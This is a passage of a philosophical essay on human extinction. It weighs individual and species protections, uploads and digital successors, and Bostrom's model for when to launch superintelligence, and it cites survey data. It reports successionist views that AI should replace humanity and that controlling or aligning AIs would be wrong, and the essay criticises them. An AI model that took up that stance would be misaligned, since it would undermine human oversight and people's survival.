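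Suppose everyone alive has their brain scanned and continues as software, and all the bodies then die. If psychological accounts of personal identity are right and machines can be conscious, nobody has died. Erler calls this a "benign" form of extinction, in which humanity disappears but the individuals who made it up survive. If animalism is right, and each of us is a living human organism, then eight billion people are dead and the software only imitates them. A floor protecting each living human would be fully kept in the first case and violated for everyone in the second.

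Whether a person survives as their upload is harder to answer if the scan leaves the body alive. A woman who wakes up afterward and hears that her upload is doing well would not usually agree to be killed on the grounds that she has already survived. Some philosophers who hold psychological accounts of identity would say that she and the upload are different people once there are two of them. Compulsory uploading would therefore risk every human life on a disputed theory. Voluntary uploading is much less troubling because people would risk only their own lives.

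**Gradually enhanced humans.** Suppose parents make small genetic changes in each generation, until after 5,000 years their descendants can no longer have children with people like us. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but no generation would have been the last. Greaves says that evolving into a new species would not in itself be cause for concern. Sauchelli suggests that animalists could accept this too if they counted organisms of later species that are properly related to ours, for instance by descent and by keeping language, tools and complex societies.

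This wider animalism has trouble with cases where people's bodies become mostly artificial. In one of Sauchelli's cases, the environment deteriorates so badly that people replace everything except their brains with artificial parts. They keep their memories and may later return to biological bodies. An animalist would have to call this our extinction, although many people who worry about extinction would think we had narrowly avoided it.

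**Artificial minds raised in human culture.** No living person would survive as one of these minds, so they resemble children more than uploads. Sauchelli argues that if mental states don't need a biological brain, conscious AI systems with lasting memories and plans might count as some of us. That seems too generous. A mind that evolved on a distant planet could also be conscious and have memories and plans, but nobody would say that its survival meant humanity had survived.

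To be humanity's heirs, artificial minds would need to be the right kind of mind and also have some relationship to humans. An adopted daughter carries on a family without sharing its genes, because her parents took her in and brought her up as their own. People might adopt artificial children in the same spirit. A million digital assistants that a company had trained on old web pages would have a much weaker claim, even if they spoke exactly like the adopted ones.

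A superintelligence might understand physics perfectly and care about nothing humans have cared about. It would still meet Bostrom's definition of humanity, because it would be intelligent and come from Earth. It could have a wonderful inner life, and a universe containing it might be much better than an empty one. But it would not continue any human projects, and Danaher's argument gives us no reason to want it as an heir.

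| Descendant | Is it one of us if we are organisms? | Is it one of us if we are minds, and machines can be conscious? | Does it carry on a human way of life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded human | No | Yes, and possibly the same person | Yes, at least at first |
| Gradually enhanced human | Yes, if the change stays biological and related species count | Yes | Probably, if the changes are modest |
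| Artificial mind raised in human culture | No | Possibly, though it is a new individual | Yes, if it shares enough of our concerns |
| Alien-minded system | No | Possibly, if it is conscious | No |

Whoever writes a species floor could choose its definition of humanity by asking which mistake would be worse. Wrongly counting digital minds as humanity could let humanity end irreversibly without anyone breaching the floor, whereas wrongly excluding them would use a small share of resources to keep a biological human population going unnecessarily. So it would be safer to require new biological generations, and to count enhanced people whose changes built up gradually and by choice.

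Excluding digital descendants from this definition needn't mean treating them badly. Sauchelli doubts that any current AI system is one of us, because he isn't convinced that consciousness like ours is possible without biology. But he compares AI systems with animals, which can deserve moral concern without being part of humanity. A digital mind could have full moral status, a guaranteed living and a vote, and its survival still wouldn't meet the floor's requirements.

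### The successionists

Some people want AI to inherit the world and don't mind whether humans remain in it. Critics and reporters call this view successionism, though not everyone who leans towards it accepts the name. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity.

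Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI could carry it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value we can't imagine, we should let it. He asks why anyone would tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". Other successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors, and say it would be wrong to control them or even to align them with human values.

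Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made a similar complaint in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, argues instead that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and that people should help this along by building advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate".

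Verdon's argument is the weakest of these. Even if the universe does tend towards greater intelligence, that doesn't make the tendency good. Human bodies tend towards death, for example, and we still use medicine to delay it.

Faggella's comparison is more interesting, but it doesn't support replacement, because one torch can light another without going out. If consciousness is precious, people have a reason to create more conscious beings and no obvious reason to get rid of the existing ones. To justify replacement, he must also assume that successors could make better use of the resources humans are using, which is the total utilitarian's argument again. The machines would also have to be conscious, because handing the future to unconscious machines would put the flame out. Successionists are aware of this problem. When the writer Robert Wright interviewed Faggella for *AI After Us* (2026),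 they discussed whether an AI's sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid.

Samuel argues that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point. Things are valuable to somebody, "and we're valuable to us". This is close to Williams's defence of loyalty to humans and has the same limit, since digital minds could make the same argument about themselves. Samuel agrees with the successionists that humanity will change. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and brain implants or gene editing could change much more. She rejects the view that technology should only cure diseases, and wants a new humanism for deciding which changes are worth making.

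Some people with successionist views work close to the centre of the AI industry, but it is unclear how common these views are there or elsewhere. Samuel says the view isn't fringe and is becoming highly influential. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy, but attendees didn't necessarily agree with the view. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Samuel also cites a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", which shows enthusiasm for speed but not for replacing people. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the author David A. Price calls people with successionist views "cheerful apocalyptics".

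Successionists also disagree about what should happen to people now alive. The transhumanists at the symposium hoped to preserve some version of humanity through life extension, enhancement and eventually uploading. A biologist there wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through the change, which leaves the fate of everyone else open. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. That reasoning would also apply to a library of human writing.

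Shiller, by contrast, wants the last humans to live in comfort, so someone can favour succession and still insist on an individual floor. Successionists who would never let anyone kill people, starve them or force them to merge with machines reject only the species floor. Faggella's reasons don't commit him to an individual floor. If all that matters is how far the flame spreads, living people have no claim to survive once their successors carry it.

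## When the two protections conflict

People who want both floors need to decide what to do when they can keep only one. The promise that no gain to other beings can justify breaching a floor doesn't settle this, because the reason for breaching one floor would be to keep the other. Suppose digital minds have left humans a fixed share of resources, and humans have to decide how to use it. Total utilitarians would rather give that share to digital minds too, but if only humans can use it, they still have a view about how humans should.

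### A million people or ten thousand

Suppose humans depend on a store of food and energy that nobody can refill for a long time. A disease has left a million people unable to have children, and the store would keep them alive for the 40 years they have left. Ten thousand healthy people in a distant settlement could continue the species, but they and their descendants would need the whole store to survive until the land recovers. It would last a population of that size 4,000 years, so giving it to either group would support 40 million years of life.

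Both choices let people starve, which breaches the floor guaranteed to each person, so an individualist has to pick the smaller breach. If the number of people on each side can break ties, as Scanlon thought, the million should get the food.

Someone who wants humanity to continue would save the ten thousand. If Frick is right that humanity has final value, only the death of the ten thousand would destroy it. The choice is harder for a defender who relies on Scheffler, because Scheffler's argument is about what living people need from their successors, and the million would be dead.

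If no digital minds could use the store, a total utilitarian would probably choose the ten thousand too. If the land recovered and their numbers grew by 1% a year, there would be eight billion of them after about 1,370 years, who would together live 40 million years in under two days. This argument assumes those lives would be good, and Mogensen points out that Parfit, in the last book published in his lifetime, wrote only that our "descendants might, I believe, make the future very good". If digital minds could use the store at 120 to 1, a total utilitarian would let both groups starve, because the digital minds would get 4.8 billion years of life from it.

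In practice, people could often divide the store. If the settlement needed help for only 200 years, 5% of the store would be enough, and the rest would keep 950,000 of the million alive. An individualist would still object, since 50,000 people would die to save 10,000, but humanity's survival would require far fewer deaths than it first seemed.

### Births that only force would restart

Suppose everyone has freely stopped having children. Governments have offered money, housing and childcare, but nobody has changed their mind. The only way left to continue the species is to force women to give birth. A stable population of 40,000 with 80-year lives needs 500 births a year, so a government could keep humanity going by forcing about 500 women a year.

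An individualist would refuse, because each woman's objection to being used would be among the strongest anyone can have, and the children who would otherwise never exist have no claim to weigh against it.

A species floor that guarantees humanity's continuation requires the forced births. A floor that only forbids anyone from imposing an end to births does not require them, so it is much easier to accept, but humanity could then end without anyone breaching it.

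Total utilitarians would let births end if digital minds were ready to use the resources. Without such successors, they would have a strong reason to force women to have children, because the happiness of everyone who would live later would far outweigh the misery of 500 women a year. They could count the fear such a government would cause everybody as a reason against force, but enough happy generations would outweigh that too.

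Stored eggs and embryos would help people avoid this choice, especially if researchers also developed artificial wombs, because a later generation that wanted children could then have them.

### Lives too long to leave room

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) estimates that people who stopped ageing and kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live about 1,400 years on average. A stable population of eight billion could then have about 5.7 million births a year. Allowing one birth for each death would maintain both protections, although most people who wanted children would wait a very long time.

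The two floors conflict only if nobody dies, and in that case humanity isn't dying out. A defender of the species floor who insists on new generations has to say what those generations would add. Frick's reason for conserving humanity seems satisfied if the same people go on living, and Scheffler assumes that people die and need someone to outlive them. New people would still bring fresh ideas, and many adults would miss raising a child. These are good reasons to set aside some places for children before the population reaches its limit, but they hardly justify killing anyone to make room.

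Someone might reply that people who have lived for centuries have lived long enough. Bostrom calls a similar idea the "full cup" view, on which living far beyond 70 doesn't make a person much better off. He thinks the idea appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study can't show how people would feel at 900, but it suggests that outsiders shouldn't decide when somebody has lived long enough.

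An individualist would protect everyone already alive, even if the first people to stop ageing then filled every available place forever and younger adults never had children. A total utilitarian would value one life of 1,400 years the same as seventeen and a half lives of 80 years, if every year were equally good. If people enjoyed life a little less after a few centuries, a total utilitarian would want to replace them painlessly with babies, provided the gain outweighed the burden of raising the babies.

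### A gamble with everyone's life

Superintelligence might cure ageing or kill everyone. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch it if only the interests of those now alive count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He leaves out future generations and digital minds with moral status.

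In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The launch time that gives people the most expected years is:

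t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the formula gives zero or less, they should launch at once. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about eight months when it starts at 20%, and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If the risk never falls, under the model they should launch immediately even at 95%, but never at 99%. Giving future years less weight favors more caution. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, and a 50% risk that never falls is too high to accept.

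In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a working system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. The best strategy in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He says the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

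His formula probably makes the waits too short. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, so 200 million of the people now alive would die in the first year. The current figure is about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day, because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. With the lower rate, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less if the calculation allows for today's population getting older.

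The model also adds up years across people, so it doesn't represent an individual floor. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97%, chosen at random. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the killing would count as an improvement under the model. Anyone who believes in an individual floor would reject this, and should be almost as reluctant to impose a 97% risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it.

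In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. His guess seems plausible, and under Bostrom's model, such people would be badly mistaken about their own interests.

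Consent doesn't settle the matter for individualists, because people would also die during a delay. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as die of ordinary causes in 15 months. A woman dying of cancer could object to a longer wait as strongly as a healthy young man could object to the risk. So individualists may disagree about a small gamble, though they would all refuse to force anyone to give birth.

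Readers raised other objections under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that people also want happy children and a world that doesn't end and that they can understand. Another thought that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. The second objection isn't quite fair, because under the simplest model a gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 3%. But that still includes a gamble with a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of ending humanity. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that it might be one part of a more complicated view.

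Someone who put humanity's survival above everything else would ignore the years that living people stood to gain and compare only the extinction risks of launching and waiting. Waiting carries a risk too, since war or an engineered plague could end humanity in the meantime. This person would choose whichever option was even slightly safer, even if waiting meant that billions died of old age or launching made no one's life longer.

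Total utilitarians are usually far more cautious than Bostrom's model. As *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* explains, Bostrom argued in his earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" that preventing extinction is far more valuable than speeding up technology, even technology that greatly extends lives. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote his conservative estimate that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Suppose each of those lives lasts 80 years and would come about with or without the cure. Giving eight billion people 1,360 extra years each would then justify an extinction risk of only about 1 in 74,000. But if happy digital minds would take over after the extinction, a total utilitarian might have no reason to refuse that risk.

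### Which floor should give way

One rule is never to let a living person die so that humanity can continue. Suppose the last power in a bunker could either keep an old man alive for another year or preserve ten thousand frozen embryos until machines could raise them. Under this rule, the man gets the power. Many individualists would be uneasy about that, and the man himself might prefer to save the embryos.

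Putting the species first has worse results. It would justify the forced births. It would also justify killing all but 40,000 people if that made humanity slightly more likely to survive.

Balancing the two protections would mean valuing humanity's continuation at a certain number of lives. If that number is a billion, the ten thousand get the store, because a billion is far more than the extra 990,000 lives that the other choice would save. A one in a thousand chance of extinction would count as a loss of nine million lives, a thousandth of the eight billion people alive plus the extra billion. It would be worth running that risk to save ten million people but not to save one million. Under this rule, unlike one that always puts the species first, tiny risks can be ignored, since a one in a trillion chance of extinction would count for less than a hundredth of a life.

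But a billion lives would also outweigh the objections of 500 women a year, so the balance would justify forcing them to give birth. It would also justify killing a million people if humanity couldn't survive otherwise. Supporters can avoid this by using the balance only to decide whom to rescue and which risks to run, and by forbidding anyone to kill or force people for the sake of the species. This combination seems better than any of the simple rules, but someone still has to choose the number.

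### What people say about extinction

One way to choose the number is to ask people how bad extinction would be. Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's, in which people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. People who choose the latter treat extinction as a distinct loss. Parfit chose the latter himself, but he expected most people to disagree.

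Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain the question and varied the description between groups. One group read about zebras, another read about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them, and a third was reminded of the long-term consequences. A fourth read that the survivors would recover and humanity would have a very long and much happier future. They then repeated the study with 855 Americans and parts of it with 196 Oxford students. They also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the percentage who thought the second difference was greater.

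| Description | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

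The sterility result is the least certain, because the difference from the basic version was statistically significant in Britain but not in America. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people don't see extinction as uniquely bad partly because they think about the victims and partly because they overlook the long term. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. This might mean that reflection leads people to Parfit's view, but Schubert and colleagues say this needs more research.

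In the basic question, with a world population of eight billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people, and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion and ends humanity. Someone who counted every death equally would find the second step worse only if they thought humanity's continuation was worth more than 4.8 billion lives. Participants who chose the first step could still value humanity's continuation at four billion lives, enough to give the store to the ten thousand. So the result doesn't show that most people care only about the number of deaths.

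Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China but didn't repeat the three-outcome test. Between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. In one American sample, 63% agreed, when asked about extinction risk on its own, that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

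These answers change too much with the wording to settle what number of lives to use. They also can't show whether humanity has final value, since a majority can be wrong about that. But they are evidence against the claims that everybody sees extinction as uniquely bad and that nobody does.

Participants in the studies also judged how bad outcomes were, not what anyone may do to prevent them. Someone who thinks extinction is by far the worst outcome can still refuse to force women to give birth. None of the descriptions mentioned digital minds. The sterility version comes closest to the Last Generation case, but there a catastrophe makes people sterile, and participants may well have imagined growing old alone with nobody to care for them. It would be useful to know how many people would still see extinction as a distinct loss if everyone had chosen not to have children, and digital minds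 looked after the last humans and went on living happily after them.
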